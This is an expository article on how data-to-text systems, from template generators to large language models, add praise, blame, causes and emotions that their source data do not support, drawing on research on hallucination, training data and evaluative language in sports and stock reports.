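# Unsupported narrative and emotional framing in data-to-text generation

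## Data-to-text generation and what the data can support

In data-to-text generation, a computer program writes prose from structured data. It may turn match statistics into a match report, share prices into a market summary, or predicted temperatures into a weather forecast. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish it from translation and summarisation by its input, which is not text, or not only text. News organisations adopted it for subjects with many figures and a standard format. When a small earthquake struck near Beverly Hills in March 2014, the *Los Angeles Times* published a report within three minutes, using a program that inserted the incoming seismic readings into a template.

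Some automatically generated reports embellish their data by adding evaluation, causal explanation or emotion that the data do not support. For example, a program that receives only a basketball score may write that the winners showed character, that a substitution changed the game, or that the crowd went home in despair. Distinguishing embellishment from fair description requires an account of when data support a sentence, and researchers disagree about parts of that account.

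### From records to prose

The source data are the records that a system receives for one report. A box score is a table of totals for each team and player in a match. A play-by-play log lists the events of a match in order, usually with the time on the clock. A price series gives the price of a share, currency or commodity at successive times. A forecast table holds predicted values, such as temperature, wind and rainfall, for specific places and hours.

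Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, print part of a box score beside a journalist's report on the same match, Orlando's 107-93 win over Detroit in November 2014. The row for Orlando's Nikola Vučević shows 25 points and 14 rebounds, which the journalist called an "impressive double-double". A double-double means ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, so a program can work it out from the row, but no comparable rule exists for "impressive". The journalist also wrote that Orlando had won three of its last four games, which nobody could learn from the player and team totals of one match. Developers call a human-written report like this a reference text when they use it to train a system or score its output.

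Older systems divide the writing into steps. Gatt and Krahmer list six:

1. Content determination: choosing which facts to include.
2. Text structuring: putting them in order.
3. Sentence aggregation: deciding which facts share a sentence.
4. Lexicalisation: finding the words.
5. Referring expression generation: deciding how to name each person or thing, for instance "Vučević" or "he".
6. Linguistic realisation: assembling grammatical sentences.

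A system for a neonatal ward would first pick out the episodes of low heart rate from a continuous signal, then order them, then put them into words. When programmers write the rules for these steps by hand, an adjective can appear only if someone wrote a rule that allows it. Thomson and colleagues accordingly treat factual errors in such systems as bugs in the code or mistakes in the source data.

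A large language model, trained on an enormous body of writing, needs none of these separate steps. The user puts the data in a prompt with an instruction such as "write a match report", and the model produces the whole text. It selects, orders and words the content internally, so an editor has no list of permitted adjectives to inspect. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, write that rule-based texts tend to be correct but stiff, while texts from neural networks tend to be fluent but not always correct. They still considered rules and templates the most reliable choice for text that a system produces on its own.

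The two approaches can also be combined. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a language model write a rule-based generator in Python, which then produced texts without the model. On WebNLG, a benchmark of short factual records, the generator's texts scored higher on automatic quality measures than those the same model wrote directly from a prompt. They also contained fewer hallucinations than those of a smaller neural model trained on the same data.

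### Harbor against Valley

The following basketball match is invented. Harbor beat Valley 102-99, and the source data consist of the scores below and nothing else.

| Team | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 20 | 25 | 30 | 27 | 102 |
| Valley | 30 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 99 |

Five statements that a report might make about the match stand in quite different relations to those figures.

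| Statement | Grade | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Harbor won 102-99" | Stated | The totals in the table |
| "Harbor trailed by ten at half-time" | Calculated | 20 + 25 = 45 against 30 + 25 = 55 |
| "A narrow win" | Norm-dependent | The margin of three, plus a norm for what counts as narrow |
| "A half-time talk turned the game" | Absent cause | Nothing in the data: no record of a talk or of its effect |
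| "Heartbroken Valley fans" | Absent emotion | Nothing in the data: no record of the fans at all |

A statement is supported if it appears in the source data or follows from them by calculation or by a stated norm. Faithfulness is the degree to which a text contains only supported statements. Hallucination is generated content that contradicts the source data or has no support in them. Embellishment is therefore one type of hallucination. The false statement "Valley won" is also a hallucination, but it is a factual error rather than an embellishment.

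Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, uses logical notation to describe how a text relates to its data. The expression *input ⊨ output* means that the output follows from the input, so if the input is true, the output must be too. Errors can be classified by checking whether the text follows from the data and whether the data follows from the text. "Harbor won" follows from the table, but the table does not follow from it, so the text is too weak and has left something out. A report that gives every quarter score and adds the half-time talk is too strong, since the table follows from the report but not the reverse. Neither "Valley won" nor "Valley's fans were heartbroken" follows from the table, and the table follows from neither. The table contradicts the claim about the winner but contains no information about the fans.

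Calculated statements look safe, yet a model can get them wrong while using nothing but the table. Suppose a report says that Harbor outscored Valley in most quarters. On the standard reading, "most R are S" requires that more than half of R be S:

|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

Here R is the set of four quarters and S is the set of quarters that Harbor won. Harbor lost the first quarter, tied the second, and won the third and fourth. Two is not more than half of four, so the statement is false, although "at least half" would have been true.

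Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, measured errors of this sort. They had four open-weight models, released in 2024 and 2025, write up to 20 such statements about each of 100 synthetic tables, then tested each statement against its table with model-written code. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored perfectly on what the researchers call grounding, because it referred only to things present in the tables, but just 48.7% of its statements passed the test. GPT-OSS-120B reached 93.8%. The code was somewhat too strict, since in a sample it accepted 46.7% of the Llama model's statements while human annotators accepted 56.3%. Even by the annotators' count, more than two in five of that model's statements were wrong.

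"A narrow win" raises a different problem, because arithmetic alone cannot show whether a win was narrow. If the newsroom has a rule that a margin of five points or fewer is narrow, the phrase follows from the table and the rule together. Such a limit is a licensing threshold, and without one the reader has to trust the writer's judgment. Van Deemter similarly asks whether a temperature above 22°C supports "It's a warm day." The answer depends on the place and the season.

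Norms can also show that a judgement is wrong. *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong* (Reiter, 2020) discusses a generated basketball report that called one team's 36% success rate on three-point shots "meager", although the league average was 35% and the opponents had managed 25%. In other cases, experts disagree. The same report said that one team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, and two annotators who knew basketball well disagreed about whether this was accurate, partly because some people count three players in a frontcourt and others count two.

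Figurative language can describe data without embellishing it. Van Deemter counts a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" as truthful for a sunny day, since readers know what the phrase means.

A reader cannot infer the half-time talk or the heartbroken fans from the table using any calculation or norm. The table does support a turnaround, because Harbor lost the first half by ten points and won the second by 13 (57-44). But it contains no information about why the game turned or how Valley's supporters felt, though their feelings are easy to guess.

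### Unsupported is not the same as false

The statements that Harbor's coach gave a rousing talk and that some Valley fans were heartbroken could be true and still have no basis in the source data. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a generated report that named a team's next opponent when the system had no fixture list. They call this pure hallucination and add that it could still be correct by luck.

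A model can also depart from its data by writing something true. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts, some deliberately altered, and told them to use only the input and preserve every value. When one altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The larger models rarely invented facts. An automatic judge found unsupported information in under 1% of texts from the two models with more than 100 billion parameters, and in roughly 4% to 13% of texts from the smallest. But these texts left far less room for additions than a match report does, because each restated only one to nine facts in a sentence or a few, and the prompts did not ask for a story.

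Some researchers do not think that support in the data is the right test. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, notes that *hallucination* can mean either text that conflicts with what is known about the world or text that does not adhere to its input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the confusion to researchers on different tasks assuming different sources of truth. Thomson and colleagues chose to judge basketball reports by whether they are true of the world. They argue that good reports should include likely inferences, such as that a Memphis home game took place in Memphis, and that a test of strict fidelity to the input would penalize these even when they are correct. Human checkers who know the sport also find it easier to look up what happened than to establish what was in a system's input. When a system draws on databases,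 documents and the internet, it may be almost impossible to specify what its input was.

These are good reasons when the disputed statement is about a venue or a score. They are weaker for embellishment, because there is often no outside record to check either. Thomson and Reiter give claims about what players were worried about as an example of statements that are impossible to check, and their protocol labels such statements separately. Thomson and colleagues report that uncheckable statements from neural systems have almost always turned out to be false, probably because the systems had no data to base them on. It is therefore more practical to ask whether a system had any grounds for writing "heartbroken Valley fans" than whether the fans were heartbroken.

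### Faithful sentences, misleading reports

A report can mislead even when the data support every sentence. One generated report stated that Marc Gasol scored 18 points for the Memphis Grizzlies and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter (2022), in *Pragmatic correctness is a challenge for NLG*, explains that readers are misled because they assume each sentence belongs to the same story as the one before it. In an earlier project on summaries for hospital doctors, a text stated that a nurse gave a baby morphine and then that the baby's temperature rose. Doctors often assumed that the morphine caused the rise, though the text did not say so.

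Position has a similar influence. In the basketball report with the "meager" shooting, one sentence mentioned the player Khris Middleton alongside the team's leading scorer. The annotator objected that this prominence suggested Middleton was a key player, although five of his teammates had outscored him.

Omission is harder to judge, because every report leaves things out. Thomson and colleagues note that a 300-word text cannot convey a thousand data points. Sometimes a fact is also left out deliberately. In *“Lying” in computer-generated texts*, van Deemter and Reiter describe a system that summarises the condition of sick babies for their families, which probably should not tell a grandmother with a heart condition that the baby may die. An omission misleads when readers wrongly assume that there was nothing to report. Van Deemter observes that if a forecast does not mention a hurricane,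 listeners may infer that none is coming.

In September 2024 the sports broadcaster ESPN published an AI-generated recap of a women's football match in San Diego. Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media, found that the 215-word recap gave the result and the scorers but never mentioned Alex Morgan, who was playing the last match of her career. ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500* opened with the two-time World Cup winner leaving the field in tears after 13 minutes. If ESPN's system received only the events of the match, its recap may have been faithful to that data even though it left out what most of the crowd would remember.

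The same problem occurs in company reports. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test of whether models can detect fraudulent accounts, counts a passage as misleading if, for example, it credits revenue growth to customer demand and omits that the company booked sales too early. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews and found that missing background was the main source of misleading impressions. The omissions rarely changed the topic and mostly distorted the perspective on it.

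Two faithful reports of the invented match can leave opposite impressions. One begins, "Harbor beat Valley after outscoring them by 13 in the second half." Another begins, "Valley led after the first, second and third quarters before losing to Harbor." Both follow from the table by arithmetic, but the first could suggest a comfortable win and the second a late collapse by the better team. The difference is due to framing, the choice of words, emphasis and omission that steers how a reader interprets the same facts.

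Researchers disagree about whether misleading framing should count as hallucination. In 2020 Reiter was unsure whether wrongly implying that a fact is important was an accuracy error. By 2025, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, he counted any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition has the merit of tracking the harm to the reader. It also requires a checker to know more. A checker can tell whether "Valley led after three quarters" is supported by comparing the sentence with one table. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. To measure that distance, the checker also needs to know what the report left out and what its readers will assume.

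## How unsupported content gets into generated reports

When a program writes "heartbroken Valley fans" from a table of scores, the phrase comes from outside the table. In a system of rules and templates, a person wrote it in advance. A neural network trained on match tables and their reports can learn it from journalists who saw the crowd. A general-purpose language model has processed many match reports before it receives any table. Its later training and the user's prompt may make its reports more dramatic, but researchers have tested this less directly.

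### Phrases that people write in advance

Ana was an early program that wrote stock market summaries. Kukich's *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* describes its report on the Dow Jones industrial average, a US share index, for 12 January 1983. The index had closed at 1083.79 the day before. It reached 1100.07 by 2:30 in the afternoon, then fell back to close at 1083.61. Ana wrote that the index "surrendered a 16.28 gain", and the number is correct (1100.07 − 1083.79 = 16.28).

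The program reached its wording in four steps:

1. It calculated facts from the prices, such as the day's high, the close and the change.
2. It applied 120 rules that looked for patterns worth reporting. One rule produced the message "mixed market" if the Dow had risen but more shares had fallen than risen.
3. It grouped the messages into paragraphs and ordered them, using 16 rules.
4. It matched each message to a phrase in a dictionary of 519 entries and used 109 more rules to fit the phrases into sentences.

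Kukich took Ana's phrases, including "were swept into a broad and steep decline", from human-written stock reports, and the phrases kept their connotations. Ana generated different descriptions of the same data on two runs. In one, the market "was pushed downhill late in the day", and in the other, prices rose "before sliding downhill". The prices support "sliding", but "pushed" suggests that something caused the fall, and a price series contains no information about causes.

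Ana's design did prevent explicit explanations of that kind. The program could report that Eastman Kodak shares had risen, but it could not add that the company had announced a new film, because its database held no company news.

Forty years later, a similar method produced some widely mocked sports reports. In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing automated recaps of high school matches. They came from Lede AI, which had grown out of Richland Source, a local news site in Ohio. One recap in Gannett's *Columbus Dispatch* described an American football game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) quotes a soccer report from the following day with placeholders in capital letters where the teams' mascots should have been. Gannett then paused the service in every local market that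 used it, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a reprint of a CNN story.

Futurism, a technology news site, attributed the articles to "a generative AI system", but Jay Allred, a co-founder of Lede AI, said the software filled in templates. In On the Media's radio interview *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, he explained that it used the scores to sort each game into a scenario, such as a close game, a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback. It then took a template for that scenario from a library and added the names and numbers. Allred said a human being wrote the "close encounter" line.

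The interviewer had found the phrase, or a similar one, in more than 140 articles Richland Source published that year, and Allred agreed that it had been in the code for years. The mascot error was a separate fault. Allred says in a fuller transcript from Awful Announcing (2023) that it came from custom code for Gannett, which the company had tested less thoroughly than usual because it wanted to launch on the opening night of the football season.

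Allred had a commercial interest in blaming a few phrases and a rushed launch, but the articles fit that explanation. Futurism found four publishers whose recaps began with "A suffocating defense". The scores were 4-0 in girls' soccer and 30-0, 21-0 and 35-0 in American football. The losing side failed to score in every game, so a zero probably triggered the template. A zero is a badly chosen licensing threshold for this phrase because it doesn't show why a team failed to score. The losers may have missed easy chances against a poor defence.

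Allred also said that a person had written every word in the database and two others had checked it, but they checked templates before anyone had played the matches. An early sample in Nieman Lab's *Why Richland Source built a system for automating high school sports articles* (2019) said that a team that won 41-19 "could use an Emily Post tutorial in manners", a reference to the etiquette writer, although a score contains no information about manners. The same article reports that Lede AI had published more than 20,000 articles with "zero inaccuracies", a count that makes sense only if it excluded such remarks.

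The data did support other phrases that readers mocked, so ridicule is a poor guide to which phrases are unsupported. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a recap that called two scoreless quarters a "Rip Van Winkle imitation" by the offences. The phrase is laboured, but readers who know the story of the man who slept for 20 years will understand that nobody scored. The data can also support "close encounter", given a norm for what counts as close.

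Hand-written phrases are at least easy to trace. Lede AI deleted the offending ones from its database, which stopped their use everywhere at once. In December 2023, Richland Source (2023) announced six improvements to the product, including a separate bank of content for each region, but none was a check on whether the wording suited the score.

### Reference texts that say more than the data

Researchers who train neural networks to write match reports need thousands of examples. Many have used RotoWire, a collection of basketball reports by sports journalists, each paired with its box score. The journalists also had sources other than the box score. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) found that about 40% of the reports' content could not be mapped to any record in the tables. Wang then examined 30 reports by hand and sorted the unsupported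 material into five types.

| Type of content | Share of unsupported items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History | 43.9% | A player's recent form or career high |
| Schedule | 21.0% | The next opponent |
| Events during the game | 14.7% | A winning shot with one second left |
| Inference | 14.7% | A player "carried" the team to victory |
| Combined statistics | 5.7% | The joint total of two stars |

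Most of these items are ordinary facts that are missing from the table. Embellishment falls mainly under inference, which Wang describes as based on subjective judgement, although it can occur in the other types too. One journalist wrote that Dwight Howard "persevered to play 30 minutes" for Houston. The journalist knew that Howard was returning from a knee injury and that the plan had been to limit him to 24 minutes, but the table shows only that he played 30.

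A network trained on such pairs learns to invent because of how training measures success:

1. The network receives a table and has to predict the journalist's report one word at a time.
2. If the next word is in the table, as with Howard's 26 points, the network can reduce its error by learning to copy the right cell.
3. If the next word is "persevered" or "Wednesday", no cell contains it. The network still incurs a penalty for failing to predict it, so it learns how often such words appear in that position.
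4. Given a new table, it produces similar words about as often, whether or not they are true of the new match.

A small calculation makes the third step clearer. Suppose that 30% of the training reports on narrow wins say that the winners "held their nerve", and that nothing in the tables distinguishes those matches from the rest. If the network gives the phrase a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

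L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.3. Never using the phrase is the only faithful behaviour, but it would make *q* zero and the penalty infinite, so training pushes the network away from it. If the network draws words according to their probability, about three in ten of its reports on Harbor's three-point win will say that Harbor held their nerve. The network learned this rate from journalists' writing, but it has no information about whether Harbor held their nerve in this match.

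The results can be incoherent as well as unsupported. Wang prints a generated sentence about Houston's 108-96 win over Denver. It says that Houston trailed by eight at half-time, outscored Denver 59-42 and won "on the road". Those figures imply a nine-point win, but Houston won by 12, and the table lists Houston as the home team.

If the mismatch between table and text causes systems to invent content, reducing it should make their output more accurate. Wang cut sentences that the tables did not support from the training texts, then retrained three existing systems with their other settings unchanged. The share of facts extracted from the output that matched the table rose from 74.8% to 79.9% in one system, from 87.5% to 91.5% in another, and from 91.9% to 93.1% in the third.

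Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, kept the journalists' texts and added to the data instead. They had found that more than 800 training sentences followed much the same pattern, giving the teams, the score and the day, and sometimes the stadium. The original tables included neither the day nor the stadium, so when a system imitated these sentences, those details had no basis in its data. They added both to the tables, along with the attendance and details of each team's next match, then trained one system ten times on the old data and ten times on the new. The share of extracted facts that matched the data rose from about 0.70 to between 0.75 and 0.77, depending on when they stopped training. The journalists' own texts scored 0.92 on the same measure.

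The two experiments are good evidence that missing data lead to invented facts, but weaker evidence about embellishment. Both relied on software that extracts names, numbers and similar details, so a system could write "persevered" in every report without changing its score. Thomson and colleagues also caution that nobody had shown how well such scores agree with human judgement. The training penalty works the same way for a verb as for a day of the week, so missing data probably lead to embellishment too, but neither team measured this.

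The two remedies also suit different content. Developers can add a stadium to a table, and even some history, although Thomson and colleagues point out that statements such as "three of his last five games" come in too many combinations to list in advance. Perseverance is harder to add because a box score has no column for it. The other remedy, Wang's, is to delete whatever the table does not support. Thomson and colleagues object that this removes some of the most common sentences in human reports, such as those about the next opponent, when the aim is to do what a human reporter does.

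### What general language models bring to the task

A general language model can write a match report without any training on RotoWire. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word in texts that include many match reports, few of which come with a box score. The argument about "held their nerve" should therefore apply even more strongly, because the model learns the wording of match reports with hardly any game data to connect it to. This is an inference from how pretraining works, not an experimental result.

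Errors in a model's report can also come from the format of its input. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, summarise basketball play-by-play logs supplied in three formats. Annotators found 3,312 factual errors in 180 summaries, or about 18 per summary. Supplying the same events as JSON, which labels each value, instead of unstructured text cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. Many of the errors therefore depended on how easily the model could process the log, and not all of them can be attributed to a tendency to dramatise.

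After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If raters enjoy a lively match report and do not check it against the box score, this process could reward embellishment. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges, so models learn to assert rather than hedge.

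The measurements support only part of that argument. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues used an open-source reward model to score short openings to answers. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm sure" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think" −1.86. The human choices in the training data showed the same aversion to hedging, and emphatic wording was slightly more common in the answers raters rejected. The models and data date from 2023 or earlier. For match reports, the results suggest pressure to drop the "perhaps" from "perhaps the half-time talk helped", but not necessarily to add "sensational".

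Other experiments found that preference training makes empty or unsupported claims more common. In tests for *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model's satisfaction ratings rose after this training, and more than 80% of its answers received the top score. On questions meant to test political neutrality, empty rhetoric increased by about 6% and unverified claims by about 4%. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four reward models all scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. In a match report, such a clause can add a claim. "Harbor won through patience rather than pace" contains two claims about Harbor's play, and the table supports neither.

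In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of rewarding style alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, purely to improve its writing. Its creative writing score rose from 16.95% to 43.35%, but the share of its document summaries containing unsupported content also rose, from 7.34% to 24.31%. When they trained it only to avoid unsupported content, that share fell to 0.72% and the creative writing score fell to 9.74%.

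This is fairly direct evidence that improving style can reduce faithfulness, though the effect did not appear in question answering, where the share of unsupported answers fell slightly, from 3.29% to 2.66%. The model trained for style also wrote longer and longer summaries, which left more room for mistakes. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used their own automatic judge to count the unsupported summaries. The source material was text, so the result may not apply exactly to box scores. Their full method rewards good writing only when the judge finds no unsupported content, and it improved both style and faithfulness over the original model.

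Researchers dispute whether an emotional tone itself causes errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write more warmly. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the warmer models made more factual errors and agreed with false beliefs more often. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the extra training could have caused the decline regardless of its tone. To separate the two causes, researchers need a comparison model trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. Both studies concern conversations with users, and their findings may not apply to generated reports, because a sympathetic reply to a worried person differs from a dramatic account of a basketball match.

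The prompt is the most obvious possible cause of unsupported content and, for reports written from data, one of the least tested. If a user supplies only four quarter scores and asks for the turning point of the match, the data do not contain the answer. A model can point this out or invent a turning point, and an instruction to be exciting could make the second more likely. Kochelka and colleagues saw few additions from large models, but their prompts did not ask for a story. A proper test would give one model the same box score with two prompts, one asking for a plain report and the other for an engaging story, and count the unsupported statements in each output. The second prompt would probably produce more embellishment, but none of these experiments made that comparison, so they cannot show how much more.

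### Ranking sentences by emotion

A system can also favour emotional content after generating sentences, when it selects which ones to show. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SUMMIR*, built such a system for sport. They used four language models to extract about 281,000 short "insights" from 7,900 news articles about 800 matches in cricket, soccer, basketball and baseball. In the cricket prompt, they asked for turning points, high-pressure moments and emotional reactions. They also told the model to use only the article and to leave a category empty if the article had nothing relevant, an option the model is not given when it is simply asked for an exciting report.

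SUMMIR then ranks the insights. It gives each sentence six scores between 0 and 1, for relevance to the sport, emotional intensity, sarcasm, distinctive vocabulary, buzzwords and the fame of the people named. A weighted sum combines them:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here each *x* is one of the six scores, and the weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. A small language model learns to order the sentences. Its reward gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement with a ranking from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.3 to agreement with the weighted sum. Kumar and colleagues included the second part to make the ranking favour "interesting" sentences, and report that emotional intensity and fame improved the results significantly.

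Two sentences about a game between Harbor and Valley might have equal scores except for emotion, where "Harbor outscored Valley by 13 after half-time" gets 0.1 and "Heartbroken Valley let a ten-point lead slip" gets 0.9. If all six scores are weighted equally, the second sentence's overall score is about 0.13 higher (0.8 ÷ 6). None of the six scores measures whether the source supports the sentence. The system checks that at an earlier stage using two automatic methods. For GPT-4o's basketball insights, one method put factual consistency at 97% and the other at 68%. Ranking doesn't create unsupported sentences, but it can move one that passed the earlier check to the top of the page.

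SUMMIR's source is also journalism, which changes what counts as support. One of its top five sentences on Australia's win over Bangladesh at the 2023 Cricket World Cup described Bangladesh's campaign as "dour". A checker comparing that sentence with the source article would accept the word if the journalist had used it, but would find no basis for it in a scorecard.

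## Words of praise, blame and drama in sports reports

A journalist reporting on a basketball match between Milwaukee and New York wrote that Milwaukee "showed superior shooting" by making 46% of their shots, while New York made "only" 41%. The percentages come from the box score, but "superior" and "only" compare them with what the journalist expected. Words that judge a fact against an expectation are called evaluative expressions. To support one, a writer needs an expected value and a fact that differs from it in the right direction by enough to deserve comment. The record of a single match usually contains the fact but not the expected value.

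### Where the expected value comes from

The linguists Maurice Langner and Ralf Klabunde developed a rule for this over three papers, two of them about cars. *Realizing a Denial of Expectation in Pipelined Neural Data-To-Text Generation* (2022) examines 19 phrases from road tests by the German automobile club ADAC in which the reviewer used "although", "surprisingly" or "unfortunately" to mark something unexpected. Langner and Klabunde trained a statistical model to use the car's other data to predict the figure each phrase described, then checked whether the real figure differed from the prediction in the direction the wording implied.

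Whether praise or blame is justified can depend on the comparison. One reviewer praised a powerful car for its low fuel consumption of 5.9 litres per 100 km. The average car in the database used 5.4 litres, so by that standard the praise was wrong. But a prediction based on horsepower alone was 6.1 litres, so the car used less fuel than expected for its power.

Predictions from 40 features of the car explained 42% of the phrases. Predictions from only the feature the reviewer mentioned, such as horsepower, explained 86%, excluding three cases where the reviewer mentioned none. Nineteen phrases are too few for firm percentages, but the difference suggests that reviewers compare a car with a simple expectation rather than with everything they know about it.

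A rule also has to specify how large the departure must be. Langner and Klabunde (2023), in *Validating Predictive Models Of Evaluative Language For Controllable Data2Text Generation*, showed car owners sentences with a number missing and asked for the lowest and highest values that would fit. In one sentence, a car with 200 horsepower "amazingly" accelerated from 0 to 60 mph, with the number of seconds left blank. The lower limits clustered around 2.5 seconds and the upper limits around 7.5. When the sentence began with "disappointingly", the lower limits clustered around 10 seconds and the upper limits around 13 and 18.

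The answers matched a simple rule quite well. Under this rule, a program predicts the value from the car's other data and allows an evaluative word if the real value differs from the prediction by more than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The study did not examine the choice between "surprisingly" and "totally surprising", and the rule does not help a writer make it. The rule also assumes that readers know the subject. Engine displacement means little to most drivers, and a strongly positive sentence about it did not significantly change what participants expected.

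### Damian Lillard's 50 points

Langner and Klabunde (2024), in *Spread and (Mis)use of Evaluative Expressions*, applied the rule to basketball, with a plain average in place of the prediction. If *x* is a player's figure, *m* the average and *s* the standard deviation, there are two licensing thresholds:

| Threshold | Praise needs | Blame needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | *x* > *m* | *x* < *m* |
| Strong | *x* > *m* + *s* | *x* < *m* − *s* |

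The directions reverse for statistics in which lower is better, such as turnovers (losing the ball to the other team). Langner and Klabunde used two averages, one across the players in the match and one across all of a player's matches in the database, so they ran four tests on each evaluative word.

Their main example is Damian Lillard, who scored 50 points for Portland in a 117-115 defeat by Toronto. Lillard averaged 24.74 points in the database, with a standard deviation of 8.81. The strong threshold for praise is therefore 24.74 + 8.81 = 33.55 points, and Lillard was almost three standard deviations above average:

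(50 − 24.74) ÷ 8.81 ≈ 2.87

GPT-3.5 called the 50 points "incredible", which the figures support. GPT-4 used both "exceptional performance" and "a solid 50 points" in the same sentence. "Solid" suits a good but ordinary game, so it understates one of the highest scores in the database.

The licensing rule can't detect this fault because it only separates figures that deserve comment from those that don't. Detecting it would require a scale with a range for each word. For example, a newsroom might reserve "solid" for performances up to one standard deviation above average and "exceptional" for those more than two above. Under those limits, GPT-4's sentence contradicts itself. Any such limits are partly arbitrary. Under the strong threshold, Lillard deserves praise for 34 points but not for 33, though no reader would notice the difference.

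### How GPT-4 judged 50 matches

For the main experiment, Langner and Klabunde drew 50 NBA games at random from SportSett, a revised version of RotoWire. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the totals for each team and player, but not the scores by quarter. Each model wrote two reports per game. In one prompt, the researchers requested a neutral summary in "non-judgemental words", and in the other, evaluative adverbs and "judgemental language". They didn't specify in either prompt whether the judgements should be positive or negative.

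In the evaluative reports, GPT-4 produced 156 evaluative adverbs, about three per report. GPT-3.5 produced six and mostly used adjectives instead. The journalists' reports on the same games contained 12. Langner and Klabunde then tested the adverbs against the thresholds. The table shows the share that passed, with the number tested in brackets.

| Threshold | GPT-4, players (86) | Journalists, players (21) | GPT-4, teams (45) | Journalists, teams (4) |
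|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match average, weak | 77% | 100% | 47% | 75% |
| Match average, strong | 50% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Own average, weak | 73% | 81% | 51% | 75% |
| Own average, strong | 29% | 38% | 22% | 0% |

About a quarter of GPT-4's judgements of players failed even the weak thresholds, meaning that the player's figure was exactly average or on the wrong side of the average. The journalists did better on every player test, but most of their judgements also failed the strictest one. Either journalists praise players for less than the strong threshold requires, or they judge them against some other expectation. An editor could impose the strong threshold as a standard, but it does not describe how people write.

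The data supported GPT-4's praise for scoring much more often than its blame. Of 31 favourable adverbs about a player's points, 28 concerned players who had scored more than the match average. Of 18 unfavourable ones, only eight concerned players who had scored less. Only one of the 18 passed the strong threshold, partly because the rule is flawed. Nobody can score fewer than zero points, so for many players no score is low enough to count. This flaw does not explain why ten of the 18 also failed the weak threshold.

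The team figures are harder to interpret. The obvious average for a match is the mean of the two teams' totals. But with only two values, the mean plus one standard deviation is always at least as high as the higher total, so neither team could exceed it. For Harbor's 102 points and Valley's 99, the mean is 100.5, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the threshold is exactly 102. This would explain the zeros for both GPT-4 and the journalists.

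It does not fit the weak threshold, though. A winning team always scores more than the mean of the two totals, and GPT-4 praised losing teams only seven times, so most of its 15 favourable adverbs about team points should have met it, but only three did. Langner and Klabunde describe the match average as an average across players and do not explain how they adapted it for teams, so the player figures are better evidence.

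Some of GPT-4's judgements were wrong by simple comparison, with no norm needed. It described Washington's 11 turnovers as "superior ball handling", although Indiana also committed 11. It called Boston's 16 turnovers "excessive", although San Antonio had 18. It also expressed regret that three Brooklyn players had performed poorly and failed to score. Their zeros were correct, but none of them had played.

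### Praise for winners, blame for losers

GPT-4's judgements closely followed the result of the match:

| Subject of the adverb | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the winning team | 31 | 2 |
| Players on the losing team | 6 | 23 |
| Winning teams | 52 | 3 |
| Losing teams | 7 | 30 |

Overall, 94% of the adverbs about winners were favourable and 80% of those about losers were unfavourable. Langner and Klabunde call this a polarity bias, meaning that the model describes winners favourably and losers unfavourably whether or not the figures justify it.

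Some imbalance would be fair, because winning teams have usually played better, and we can't tell from the counts alone how much of it is unjustified. The stronger evidence is how much of the blame failed the weak threshold, along with individual errors. For example, GPT-4 wrote that D'Angelo Russell "struggled with his shooting" when he had made 50% of his shots. His own average was 40% and the average for all players was 35%, so neither comparison supports the criticism. In another report, GPT-4 called a team's 43.75% shooting "commendable".

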